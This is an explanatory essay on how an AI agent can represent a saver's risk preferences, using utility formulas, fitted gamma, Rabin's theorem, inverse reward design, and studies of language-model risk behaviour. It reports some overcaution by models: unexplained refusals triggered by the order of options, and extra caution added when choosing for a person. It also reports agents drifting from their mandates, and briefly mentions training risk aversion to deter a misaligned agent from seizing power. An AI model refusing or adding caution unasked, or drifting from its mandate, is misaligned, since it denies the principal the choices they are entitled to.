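The agent can use a utility function to determine whether Dana would risk $10,000 for an even chance of gaining $24,000. The examples in her mandate don't settle this, and no limit on losses can. For Dana, with $50,000 in savings and a gamma of 3, taking this offer would be as bad as losing $236, so the agent should refuse it.

Someone first has to choose a formula and fit it to Dana's choices. The agent can then calculate with the formula, follow example choices in its prompt, or run on a model trained on thousands of choices that the formula generated.

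### Choosing and fitting the formula

The standard formula keeps relative risk aversion constant. Its main rival keeps absolute risk aversion constant, which means that a person treats a bet of a given size in the same way however rich they are:

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

Here x is a change in wealth and α is the person's risk aversion per dollar. With $50,000 in savings, a gamma of 3 corresponds to an α of 3/50,000, or 0.00006. Taking the $20,000 offer is then as bad for Dana as losing $885 under the standard formula, or $997 under the other. If she inherited $450,000, the standard formula would value the offer at a gain of about $4,330, while the other would still value it at a loss of $997. The standard formula is the better choice for an agent that will manage her savings for decades.

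The next step is to find the gamma that best explains her answers. People sometimes answer inconsistently, so economists usually assume that a better option is more likely to be chosen, without being certain. The logistic choice model expresses this as

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (V(accept) − V(refuse))))

V is the value of each option, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If the options are equally good, the person has a 50% chance of accepting. If V is the certainty equivalent in dollars and β is 0.002, Dana has a 73% chance of picking an option that is $500 better and a 95% chance of picking one that is $1,500 better.

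We can apply this to the four answers she gave when her agent measured her risk tolerance. Each offer had even odds and a possible loss of $10,000.

| Possible gain | Dana's answer | Chance of that answer at gamma 2 | At gamma 3 | At gamma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Refuse | 14% | 85% | 99% |
| $40,000 | Accept | Over 99% | 97% | 12% |
| $28,000 | Accept | Over 99% | 66% | 3% |
| $23,000 | Refuse | 3% | 69% | 99% |
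| All four | | 0.5% | 38% | 0.4% |

A gamma of 3 explains her answers far better than 2 or 4. The method also tolerates a mistaken answer. If she had accepted the first offer by accident, her four answers would have a 6.4% chance at gamma 3 and 2.9% at gamma 2, so 3 would still fit better.

Many studies use utilities for V instead of certainty equivalents, and this can cause serious errors. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows that in many models of noisy choice, both formulas above imply "reversals", meaning that the model predicts a more cautious person will take the riskier option more often. In Dana's case, with wealth in dollars, the difference in utility between accepting and refusing the offer is about 17,000 times smaller at gamma 4 than at gamma 3. So a β that made someone at gamma 3 refuse reliably would make someone at gamma 4 choose almost at random. Certainty equivalents avoid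 this problem whenever one option is a sure amount.

The questions also have to match the formula. If the formula includes a separate number for loss aversion, a price list made up entirely of prizes can't measure it, because only gambles that mix gains and losses can, as *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) points out.

Before anyone relies on the fitted function, they should check that it predicts answers left out of the fit. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted about ten kinds of utility function to the choices of six language models. The best function for each model predicted between 60% and 94% of the choices left out of the fit, compared with 50% for guessing. At the low end, the function describes very little of how the model chooses. A function fitted to a person's answers could do just as badly if the person answers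 carelessly or follows some other rule.

### Letting the agent calculate

The most direct way to use the function is to put it in a small program that the agent can call. For each option, the agent lists the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and the program returns a certainty equivalent. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) uses a similar tool with language models that play human decision-makers. The tool scores a proposed solution with the decision-maker's utility function but can't change it.

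With this design, the model doesn't have to work out what "cautious" means. Dana can see in the log which outcomes, odds and gamma went into each decision. Since more money always has a higher utility, the program never picks an option that pays less than another however things turn out. In the sealed-bid auctions of *Engineering Simplicity*, where risk instructions moved bids away from the best one, the program would pick the best bid at any gamma.

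Recent models already tend to calculate expected value, but with the wrong utility function for Dana. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, and GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.5, which was exactly risk-neutral on the scale they used. Older models moved towards neutrality when they could reason before answering or saw all the sure amounts together. Both conditions make averages easier to work out, so the researchers suspect that newer models give steadier answers because they calculate the expected value.

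The results changed when the prizes were in dollars. Each gamble gave the model an even chance of winning half the average prize or one and a half times it. Claude Opus 5 valued the gamble at a discount of about 5% to the average prize when that average was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's discount rose from zero to about 8%. Dana's would be almost zero at $10 and 33% at $10 million. If Opus 5 used its own risk tolerance, it would be too cautious with her small sums and too bold with very large ones.

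Some models also change their attitude to risk when they choose for a person. Kimi K3 valued the token gamble at 9.6 for itself and 7.8 for a human, and four of the other eight models were also more cautious for people than for themselves. An agent like this might add its own caution to the caution already in Dana's gamma. This would be less likely if the program ranked the options and the agent could depart from the ranking only if it told Dana why.

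### Examples and training in small models

A developer could instead try to get the model to choose in line with the utility function without using a program. Wang and colleagues compared several ways to do this in open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

The first test used ordinary prompts and a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance, on which a score of 18 or less is low and 33 or more is high. With neutral prompts, the six models scored between 23 and 28. Prompts that described a cautious person, such as a retiree who can't afford losses, lowered the scores to between 15 and 25. Prompts that described a bold person, such as an aggressive young trader, raised them to between 31 and 45. The prompts moved every model in the right direction, but by very different amounts.

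Wang and colleagues next tested language models against an exact target. They generated thousands of pairs of lotteries, with average prizes of $100 to $1,000, and used a known utility function and the logistic model to choose from each pair. They then put up to 40 of these choices in a language model's prompt and asked it to choose between new lotteries in the same way. Agreement with the target was no better with 40 examples than with none, whichever language model or style of prompt they used.

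That result may not hold for stronger models. In recent experiments with frontier models, agents predicted people's choices better from those people's other choices than from their stated preferences. Agents given the other choices predicted about as well as standard expected utility models.

Training worked much better, even in the small models. Wang and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the target's choice, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to make the target's choice more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO did better in 32 of 36 comparisons. The table gives the range of DPO results across the six models. The ceiling is the target function's own score, which is below 100% because the logistic model makes some of the target's choices random.

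| Target function | Agreement, two options | Ceiling | Agreement, four options | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma of 1 | 85–92% | 94% | 73–79% | 86% |
| Gamma of 0.71 | 86–94% | 97% | 77–83% | 92% |
| Gamma of −5 (risk-seeking) | 94–98% | 99.9% | 79–86% | 99.6% |
| Constant absolute, α = 0.0004 | 88–96% | 99% | 76–90% | 96% |
| Constant absolute, α = 0.008 | 86–92% | 99% | 81–94% | 96% |
| Prospect theory | 85–93% | 95% | 71–79% | 84% |

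The models were 2 to 13 percentage points below the ceiling with two options, and 2 to 21 points below it with four options, which they had not seen in training. Lower ceilings explain some of the fall in agreement, but not for the risk-seeking target. Its choices were still almost perfectly predictable, yet the models' agreement with it fell to between 79% and 86%.

High agreement doesn't prove that a model has learned the right degree of caution, because many questions have the same answer for almost everyone. One sample question offers a choice between an even chance of $100 or $200 and a 60% chance of $120 with a 40% chance of $140. If only the prizes count, anyone with a gamma below about 2.9 should take the first option. A better test for Dana's agent would use questions that people at gamma 2 and gamma 4 answer differently.

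The small prizes would be a problem for Dana too. Her utility function applies to her total savings, so an even chance of $200 or $1,800 would be worth about $981 to her, close to the average of $1,000. A model trained on her choices between such lotteries would learn to treat her as nearly risk-neutral and might accept the $20,000 offer. The training examples need to include losses as large as those her agent could cause.

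Wang and colleagues also gave the trained models a questionnaire about risky activities in five areas. The training changed answers about money much more than answers about ethics, health and safety, recreation or social life. This partly helps Dana, since her agent shouldn't book flights according to how she invests. But a developer who wanted one model that is cautious in every task couldn't get it by training on lotteries alone.

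The model with the risk-seeking target also rated risky activities as less dangerous than the other models did. If training makes an agent bolder by making it underestimate danger, the agent will give Dana misleading odds when she asks how risky something is.

### Training a lasting attitude

Two 2026 studies trained somewhat newer models to be risk-averse for a different purpose. The aim was for an AI agent whose goals had gone wrong to prefer a small, safe reward for cooperating with people over a slim chance of seizing far more.

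In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested it on gambles with astronomically large prizes. Before training, the model chose the safe option in 2% of the large gambles. It did so in about 70% after supervised fine-tuning, 52% after DPO and 39% when the researchers adjusted its internal activity directly. Caution learned from small sums carried over to enormous ones, but the best-trained models still took the long shot about a third of the time.

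In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters a written character. It included a formula for constant absolute risk aversion, with an α of 0.01 per dollar, and instructions to calculate the expected utility of each option. All four models readily followed the character when it was in the prompt. The researchers then trained copies to behave the same way without the prompt, by comparing each copy's answers with those of the prompted model.

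Character training worked much better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models in the main test, where the models chose from a menu of gambles. Changing the format reversed the pattern. When the decision was part of a longer document, for example, or the odds were in words, the best character-trained Qwen copies matched the formula 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained directly on menus. The menu-trained Gemma models did at least as well as the character-trained ones.

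Both kinds of training produced some serious errors. When asked to divide a budget instead of picking from a menu, models trained on menus often put everything into the gamble. The largest character-trained Gemma model skipped the calculation and was too cautious on every question designed to detect excessive caution. Adding worked examples to the written character usually made the trained models agree with the formula less often. In all four models, the training also strengthened the preference for immediate rewards, which would be bad in an agent that manages retirement savings.

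These tests don't settle how well a stronger model could follow a formula. Dhoot and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning mode, and on the menu test they told the models not to explain their calculations. A frontier model that could run code should do the arithmetic easily, and its errors would more likely come from the outcomes and odds it entered.

The α in this experiment would make an agent far too cautious with Dana's savings. At $50,000, it corresponds to a gamma of 500. The agent would put about $154 in stocks and refuse any 50-50 bet that could lose more than $69, however large the possible gain. Under the written character, the model should apply this caution only to its own resources and follow users' preferences when handling theirs. But in the Gemma models, some of the trained caution carried over to a user's money. A provider that builds on a model with this kind of safety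 training should check for the same effect.

Training a separate model for every customer would also be expensive. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explores using one model that takes the desired risk level as an input and has to handle levels it wasn't trained on. The level is expressed in terms of expected shortfall, so a provider would still have to convert each customer's gamma into that measure.

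### Why small bets give absurd curves

Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved that refusals of small bets imply absurd refusals of large ones. The theorem assumes only that a person maximises expected utility, prefers more wealth to less, and values each extra dollar no more than the one before. Fitting Dana's gamma to questions about $100 could therefore make the agent refuse large bets that she would accept, although it would be easier than using questions about $10,000.

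Someone who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth must value the next $110 no more than the last $100. A dollar at the top of that $210 range is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much to them as a dollar at the bottom. The same argument applies at every level of wealth, so the value of a dollar falls by at least 1/11 with every $210 of extra wealth.

At that rate, even an infinite gain has a limited value. The shrinking steps add up to at most 210 × 11 = $2,310, measured by what a dollar is worth to the person today. Each dollar lost, by contrast, is worth more than the one before. By the same steps, losing $1,700 takes away more than $2,310 of today's dollars, so the person would turn down a bet with even chances of losing $1,700 and winning any prize, however large. Rabin's tighter calculation lowers that loss to $1,000.

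*Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000), a short companion chapter, gives more examples. Someone who always refuses to risk $100 to win $105 on a coin flip must also refuse to risk $2,000 to win any sum. Similar results hold without assumptions about how the person would bet if they were very rich. If we know only that they refuse to risk $100 to win $125 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $100,000, then with $90,000 they must refuse an even chance of losing $600 or gaining $36 billion.

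The table shows what would happen if Dana's agent fitted the standard formula to someone with her savings who was indifferent between accepting and declining each bet. The last column uses the earlier assumptions about stocks.

| Even chance of | Gamma that fits | Largest loss the agent would risk at even odds for any gain | Amount in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $100 or gaining $110 | 45 | About $770 | $1,700 |
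| Losing $100 or gaining $200 | 240 | About $144 | $320 |
| Losing $10,000 or gaining $25,600 | 3 | About $14,600 | $25,700 |

The second row is close to the median answer in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, so an agent that relies on typical answers to a setup quiz could put almost nothing in stocks.

Economists have three main replies. Rabin's own explanation is loss aversion. If people judge a bet by its gains and losses relative to their current wealth, they can dislike losing $100 without the value of an extra dollar falling to almost nothing as they get richer.

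Another is narrow framing, the habit of judging each bet on its own. Someone who does this may refuse the $200 flip every day for a hundred days, yet accept all hundred flips as a package.

The last reply keeps expected utility but drops the assumption that people consider their total wealth. If utility depends only on the money at stake in each bet, we can't infer from a refused bet how the person would value a dollar if they were richer, so the first step of Rabin's argument fails. Holt and Laury's coefficients describe utility functions of this kind. But an agent with such a function ignores its principal's wealth. It would treat a possible $10,000 loss the same way whether Dana had $50,000 or $500,000.

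All three could be right about different people, but none of them justifies using a curve fitted to $100 bets for decisions about Dana's savings. Her agent can use a gamma fitted to large stakes, which makes it nearly risk-neutral about small ones, and add loss aversion only if she wants it to.

### What the formula leaves out

Dana's function ranks amounts of money, so the agent has to express everything else in dollars or ignore it. Suppose she is flying to her sister's wedding. A $300 ticket has a tight connection and a 10% chance of getting her there too late, while a direct flight costs $500. If only money counts, the agent should buy the cheaper ticket. The direct flight is better if missing the wedding would be at least as bad for Dana as losing about $2,000, so the agent needs to know what the wedding is worth to her. Her gamma hardly affects the answer at these prices.

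Models may overlook important factors that the numbers leave out. Mikaelson and colleagues found that many of the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were surprisingly insensitive to details such as legal constraints and treated each situation as a purely numerical gamble. Giving such a model a formula could reinforce this tendency.

Someone also has to decide when to measure the outcome. Suppose a person weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains, the typical figure from Tversky and Kahneman's model. If they judge a single coin flip that either gains $200 or loses $100, it scores 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 225 = −12.5, so they refuse. If they judge the total after two flips, they have a 25% chance of gaining $400, a 50% chance of gaining $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. That scores 100 + 50 − 112.5 = +37.5, so they accept. An agent that measured the outcome after every flip would therefore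 make the opposite choice for this person from one that measured it after every second flip. The measurement date also matters for Dana's savings, especially if she plans to buy a house soon.

The agent also needs accurate probabilities. At a gamma of 3, Dana should refuse the $20,000 offer at even odds but accept it if the chance of gaining is above about 53.5%. An agent that mistook 50% for 54% would make the wrong choice even if its utility function were exactly right. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided which contracts to take on using their own estimates of whether they would succeed. Their choices were approximately rational given those estimates, so any error in the estimates would also affect their decisions.

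Dana may also disagree with her agent about the odds. If she thinks a stock is likely to fall and the agent doesn't, her gamma doesn't determine whose forecast to use. She could tell the agent to use its own estimates for index funds and hers for companies she knows well, and to show her the odds whenever a small change in them would reverse the decision. When nobody has a reliable estimate, the formula alone isn't enough.

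### Learning from what people do

An agent could skip the questions and fit the utility function to years of Dana's trades. The logistic model works for trades as well as for test gambles, as long as the agent knows what else she could have bought. With enough trades, her random mistakes largely cancel out, but not her systematic ones.

Suppose Dana sold all her stocks after each of the last three crashes. Three explanations fit the sales equally well, but each calls for different behaviour from her agent. If her gamma is much higher than 3, the agent should hold fewer stocks all the time. If she expected prices to keep falling, it should discuss her forecast with her. If she panicked each time and regretted it a month later, it should remind her of her plan and wait a day, as her mandate requires.

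A fourth crash wouldn't necessarily settle the matter, because she might sell again for any of the same reasons. In the logistic formula, her choices depend on β multiplied by the difference in value between the options. If we make β negative and reverse the sign of every value, the two changes cancel and the predictions stay the same. Her record therefore fits a person who usually picks what she prefers just as well as it fits a person with the opposite preferences who usually picks what she likes less. Nobody would believe the second description, but her choices alone can't rule it out, so anyone who fits a utility function has to assume that people mostly choose what they want.

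More realistic mistakes cause the same problem. In the Chinese robo-adviser's trial, customers who saw the boldest answers first ended up in higher risk-tolerance bands. A utility function fitted to their answers would include the effect of the answer order as part of their risk tolerance.

The agent needs evidence beyond Dana's choices to separate her preferences from her mistakes. It can offer her the same options in a different order, note which trades she later reversed, and ask her about a past sale once the market is calm. Her answers are still open to interpretation. A provider that treated every cautious choice as panic could make any client look like a bold investor, so the agent should show Dana which of her past choices it treats as mistakes and let her correct the list.

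## Which formats hold up in unfamiliar situations

Dana was thinking of stock funds and bonds when she wrote her mandate, chose her limits and answered the questions that gave her a gamma of 3. Eventually her agent will face a decision she never considered. That decision could be unfamiliar in at least seven ways, and a different format tends to fail first in each.

- Larger stakes. Labels break first, because "cautious" doesn't specify how much money should make the agent cautious. Dana accepts the $200 flip and refuses the $20,000 version of it.
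- A new domain, such as travel instead of savings. The utility function breaks first. It ranks sums of money, so it can't weigh a missed wedding until someone puts a price on it.
- A new type of option. Numeric limits break first, because they restrict only the actions their author knew about. If the agent guarantees a friend's $15,000 debt, no money leaves Dana's account that day, so a $200 cap on payments doesn't stop it.
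- Unknown probabilities. Limits on the chance of a loss break first, since they give no answer until someone estimates the chance.
- Different framing, meaning the same outcomes in other words. Labels break first, because a model works out what its label implies from the wording of each choice.
- A long run of linked choices, where each decision changes the starting point for the next. Caps on single transactions break first, because small steps add up.
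- A change in the principal's life. Numeric limits break first again. A figure of $2,000 carries no record of why Dana chose it, so the agent can't tell whether an inheritance or a new baby has made it obsolete.

### A loan in all four formats

Suppose a local bakery asks to borrow $15,000 from Dana for a year at 12% interest. She gains $1,800 if it repays the loan and loses the whole $15,000 if it defaults. Her agent finds only patchy data on similar businesses and puts the chance of default between 2% and 15%. The money would otherwise stay in bonds, which we again assume are perfectly safe and pay no interest.

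A label such as "moderately cautious" gives the agent a direction but no threshold. The agent might refuse the loan because everything depends on one borrower, or accept it because it resembles a bond and 12% sounds generous. It could easily give the same answer at 2% as at 15%, even though Dana would want different answers.

Dana's mandate requires the agent to keep half her savings in bonds and bars it from buying shares in single companies. A loan isn't a share, and a bond is a kind of loan, so a literal reading allows the loan to the bakery. But she wrote the rule about single companies to avoid large losses, which is a reason not to lend so much to one bakery. Her last instruction is that when the agent is unsure, it should choose something she can undo, and ask. Nobody can undo the loan for a year, so the agent should wait for her answer. That is a sensible result, but Dana still has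 to work out the answer herself.

The numeric limits from earlier examples disagree with one another:

| Limit | When it allows the loan |
|---|---|
| $5,000 in a separate account | Never |
| At most a 5% chance of losing over $2,000 | If the chance of default is 5% or less |
| Expected shortfall of at most $3,000 | If the chance of default is about 1.4% or less |

The 5% limit is close to Dana's real threshold only by luck. If the bakery offered 30% interest, she should accept up to about a 13% chance of default, but the limit would still be 5%. The same limit also allowed option A, which had a 4% chance of losing $30,000.

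The utility function gives an exact threshold. On the scale used earlier, Dana's $50,000 has a utility of −2.00. Repayment would leave her with $51,800 (utility −1.863) and default with $35,000 (utility −4.082). The loan is exactly as good as doing nothing when the chance of default is

(2.000 − 1.863) / (4.082 − 1.863) = 6.2%

She should accept below that and refuse above it. A risk-neutral person would accept up to 10.7%, which is $1,800 divided by $16,800.

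| Chance of default | Average result | What the loan is worth to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Gain of $1,464 | $1,194 |
| 5.5% | Gain of $876 | $183 |
| 8.5% | Gain of $372 | −$637 |
| 15% | Loss of $720 | −$2,285 |

But the formula doesn't determine which row the agent should use. If the agent takes the ordinary average of 2% and 15%, it gets 8.5% and Dana should refuse, but if it takes the geometric mean, it gets about 5.5% and she should accept. Measuring her gamma again wouldn't help much, because the threshold only falls from 7.5% at a gamma of 2 to 5.0% at a gamma of 4, a much narrower range than the agent's 2% to 15% for the bakery.

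A rule for ambiguity aversion would need another number, the weight Dana gives the worst case. Suppose the agent's best estimate is 5% and the worst chance it considers possible is 15%. Dana should then refuse if that weight is more than about 12%. Nobody has asked her for it, and it can't be inferred from her gamma.

The formula can at least show whether more research is worthwhile. If the chance of default were equally likely to be 2% or 15%, Dana should pay up to about $580 for a report that settled which it was.

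The threshold also applies only to a single loan. Suppose three businesses each ask for $15,000 on the same terms, with a 5% chance of default. Measured separately against Dana's $50,000, each loan is worth about $324 to her, so the agent would make all three. But if a single recession would ruin all three borrowers, she would have a 5% chance of ending up with $5,000. Making all three loans would then be as bad for her as losing about $29,200. The agent has to value the loans together and know how their risks are connected.

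If Dana inherited $450,000, the formula would raise the threshold for the bakery loan from 6.2% to about 10.2% once someone entered her new wealth. Her label and her limits would stay the same. If she had a baby instead, the threshold would also stay the same unless someone measured her gamma again or entered the new costs. In her mandate, Dana told the agent to ask about a house, a new job or an illness, but she didn't think to include a baby.

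### Treating instructions as evidence

An agent can treat its instructions as evidence of what the principal wants, rather than as a complete definition, and rely on them most in situations like those their author had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea for robots.

In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour. It gives points for reaching a target and favours dirt paths over grass. Alice never thinks about lava, so her formula doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the formula literally drives straight through. Inverse reward design works like this:

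1. The robot considers many aims Alice might really have. Some penalise lava and some don't.
2. For each aim, it calculates how likely she would have been to write her formula. It assumes that she tends to write formulas that work well, by her real standards, in the places she had in mind.
3. It uses these likelihoods to work out how probable each aim is. Alice's test maps contained no lava, so aims that differ only about lava explain her formula equally well. The robot therefore remains unsure about lava.
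4. It takes the route that does best under the least favourable of the plausible aims. Some of them make lava disastrous, so it goes around.

The second step uses the formula

P(written formula | real aim) ∝ e^(β × V)

where V is the average value, by Alice's real aim, of the behaviour that her formula produces in the places she had in mind. β measures how good she is at writing formulas. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

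The cautious fourth step is essential. If the robot instead maximised its average score across the possible aims, it would act as if it were certain of the average aim, and its doubts about lava would not affect its behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this on small simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than literal ones, even when they had no separate category for lava. All the robots did worse when they first had to sort each square into dirt, grass or target, because they could mistake lava for the target. An agent that files the bakery loan under "bonds" similarly loses the information that the loan is something new.

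For Dana, the equivalent of lava is money she can't get back for a year. She can sell her stock fund and bonds whenever markets are open, so her mandate gives little evidence of how much she would mind locking up $15,000. She might not mind at all, or she might mind as much as losing $500 or $1,500. If the chance of default is 2%, the loan is worth $1,194, $694 or −$306 to her in those three cases. The average is positive, but an agent that plans for the least favourable case refuses the loan.

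That refusal could be the wrong choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones. If Dana doesn't mind the lock-up, refusing costs her $1,194, and an agent that refused every unfamiliar option would be much more cautious than she is. This caution is also added to her gamma, which already reflects her dislike of losing money. Ouyang and colleagues similarly worry that safety training can discourage valuable risks.

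Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot's uncertainty to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. Dana's agent should ask, "Would you mind not being able to use this $15,000 for a year?"

Even the cautious choice depends on the agent's default, which is the behaviour it compares each option with when planning for the worst case. If the default is to do nothing, the agent will tend to do nothing when unsure. In the robot tests, the default that worked best was the behaviour the designer had in mind. After a 30% fall in stocks, doing nothing would leave Dana with 41% in stocks, while the behaviour she had in mind would restore the half-and-half mix. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes another form of caution, which is to prefer actions whose score varies little between the plausible aims.

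The method also can only represent uncertainty about aims that someone has included. If nobody includes the possibility that Dana dislikes locking up her money, the agent will treat the loan as an ordinary gamble.

### Do attitudes carry over to new stakes and domains?

Most experiments on language models have tested the narrower question of whether an attitude to risk stays the same when the situation changes. Larger sums make most frontier models more cautious. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average prize from $10 to $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5's discount for risk grew from about 10% to 24%. Two smaller open models stayed within 4% of risk-neutral. Someone who tested Sonnet 5 with $1,000 before trusting it with a large pension fund would probably underestimate how cautious it would be with the fund.

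All these gambles had even odds, so they don't show how the models would treat a small chance of a very large loss, as in the bakery loan.

Zhang and colleagues found that their models kept some of their caution when the sums went from small to enormous. They also trained a reward model, which scores answers instead of making choices. It ranked properly risk-averse reasoning above reasoning that was risk-neutral or too cautious in 99.6% of pairs. The models that made the choices were much less reliable, so recognising the right attitude to risk may be easier than acting on it.

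Wang and colleagues found that training changes a model's attitude to risk more steadily than prompts or examples do. The trained attitude can also spread to other goods. In Dhoot and colleagues' Gemma models, caution about money carried over strongly to computing time and more weakly to saving lives. Dhoot and colleagues also wrote some characters as procedures ("When a risk is small and tolerable...") and others as statements of identity ("I am risk-averse, not timid"). In a format left out of training, all four models chose the properly cautious option more often when trained on the identity statements than on the procedures.

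Models with no assigned risk attitude often keep the same ranking, from most cautious to boldest, across different tasks. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone past obstacles, sorting patients by urgency and choosing investments. Each model rated the danger before making a decision, so the researchers could distinguish boldness from a failure to notice risk.

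Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The models' order changed between tasks when they were ranked by how sharply their decisions changed as the danger rose. A test in one domain might therefore show that a model is bolder than others without showing when it would stop. The models also covered a narrower range of risk attitudes than the people did, so choosing a model for its default attitude to risk wouldn't suit every principal.

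A realistic story can change the choices of a model that seems risk-neutral on a bare gamble. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed close to neutral in most stories, including ones about crops and public transport. The exception was a story about a teachers' pension fund, where both models were strongly risk-averse when choosing between a certain return and an even chance of earning 12% or 2% a year. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious in 9 of 13 stories than you would predict from the numbers alone. A developer who tested Sol only on bare gambles would misjudge how it handles risk in investing, which is what Dana needs it for.

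Many newer models also engage less with the scenario. Among replies that chose the option with the higher average, the share that didn't engage with the scenario at all rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. These tests didn't include a mandate, but a mandate is useful only if the model identifies when its details apply.

An agent may not need to keep the same attitude to risk everywhere. The German survey and Pham and colleagues' racing game showed that people's attitude to risk in one setting is only a limited guide to their attitude or behaviour in another. If an agent applied Dana's attitude to investments just as strictly to flights, it might be more consistent than she is and therefore represent her less faithfully.

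### The same choice in different words

To test framing, Mikaelson and colleagues reworded one gamble in 37 ways without changing the information. They also added 31 sentences that shouldn't affect the choice, such as one mentioning that a financial adviser would review the answer. The valuations from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed. Claude Opus 5's valuation of a gamble worth 10 tokens on average varied by about 0.9 tokens, even after excluding the most extreme fifth of the versions. It also changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the guaranteed amounts were shown all together or one at a time.

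The order of the options can even affect whether a model answers. In a story about how much independence an AI system should have, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the wording triggered a safety filter, but the refusals came without a stated reason. If Dana's agent refused like this, it would in effect be extremely cautious, even though she hadn't asked for that.

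Models also tend to be more cautious when a gamble has a stated consequence. Eight of nine models changed their choices when tokens determined something else, such as computing power or money for a person. Of the 20 clear shifts, 18 were towards caution. Gemini 3.8 Flash valued the gamble 0.67 tokens lower when each token was worth $10 to a person. An agent that matches Dana's choices in a test with imaginary tokens may therefore be too cautious with her money.

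*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that models' appetite for risk depends on how a scenario is described, not only on whether it involves gains or losses. This may reflect human habits in their training data. The paper cites research from seven European countries in which people were more cautious about health than in an equivalent scenario about a bomb. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since the same number can mean different things in different settings. But there is no good reason for Dana's agent to be bolder when the bakery describes its loan as "95% safe" than when it describes a "5% chance of losing everything".

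A mandate may hold up better under rewording if it states specific consequences. When a story mentioned only a lower quantity, such as less revenue, rewording moved the models' switching point by 15% to 24% of the distance between the gamble's two outcomes. When the low outcome had a stated consequence, such as regulators seizing a bank, rewording moved the switching point by 1% to 6%. Mikaelson and colleagues compared only a few cases of each kind, but the result suggests that Dana's line about losing her job with less than $15,000 available would hold up better than a general request to be careful.

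### Drift over a long run

Drift is a gradual change in an agent's choices while its instructions stay the same. *FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models that each managed $10,000 for 200 simulated trading days, holding cash or a single risky asset. Each agent got one of three descriptions that combined a personality with trading instructions. The researchers decided that the most cautious investor should hold 100% in cash, the balanced one 50% and the growth-seeking one 20%. Some agents got their description only at the start, while others also got a daily reminder of their goal.

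In a flat market, agents without reminders held an average of 36% in cash, compared with 49% for agents with reminders. In a crash, the largest fall from a peak averaged 26% for agents without reminders and 23% for agents with them. The gap between the two groups in the crash was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the simulation as in the first.

Safder and colleagues conclude that mandates lose influence as market information accumulates. The crash is weak evidence for this, because the panic began only after day 80 and losses were measured cumulatively, so the gap could have widened even if the mandates had kept their full influence. The paper also describes the agents without reminders as stateless, with each day's choice depending only on the original description and that day's market data. Small purchases could therefore add up even if the agents forgot nothing. An agent that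 spent 1% of its remaining cash each day would have only 13% of its starting cash after 200 days.

In the flat market, reminders helped the cautious agents in 17 of the 18 models but made the growth-seeking agents worse in 16. The growth reminder told agents to "CHASE THE BIG WINS", which encouraged needless trading when prices were flat. Irrelevant legal text of the same length, inserted in place of the reminder, had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the reminder's content seems to matter more than the interruption.

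Even when reminders helped, they didn't keep agents on target. Given the cautious description, Sonnet 4.6 held about 10% in cash without reminders and 27% with them, far below the researchers' target of 100%. Reminders made Qwen2.5-7B's explanations sound more in character but worsened its trading. Dana should judge drift by her agent's holdings rather than by how cautious it sounds.

### Comparing the formats

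A small additional test in the same study comes closest to comparing formats. Safder and colleagues replaced the personality with two plain sentences that gave a cash target and a general attitude to risk. In the flat market, all three models tested perfectly followed the instruction to stay entirely in cash, with or without reminders.

The test shows that models can stick to a number, but it doesn't show that a number represents the person better than a description does. The cautious description didn't include the 100% target. It described someone who likes index funds and bonds and is building a nest egg, so buying some of the only investment available was a reasonable interpretation.

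*OpenPM* (2026), a test system for AI portfolio managers, converts words into numerical limits once, at the start. "Conservative" limits each holding to 5% of the portfolio, "balanced" to 10% and "aggressive" to 25%. A language model translates free descriptions, such as "a cautious retiree", into similar limits. Software enforces the limits, so they can't drift, but they leave out the reasons behind the words. The bakery loan would take up 30% of Dana's savings, so even the aggressive setting would forbid it, however small the chance of default. If a description is unclear or contradictory, the system flags it and uses the balanced settings, which could be too risky for a cautious person who expressed themselves badly.

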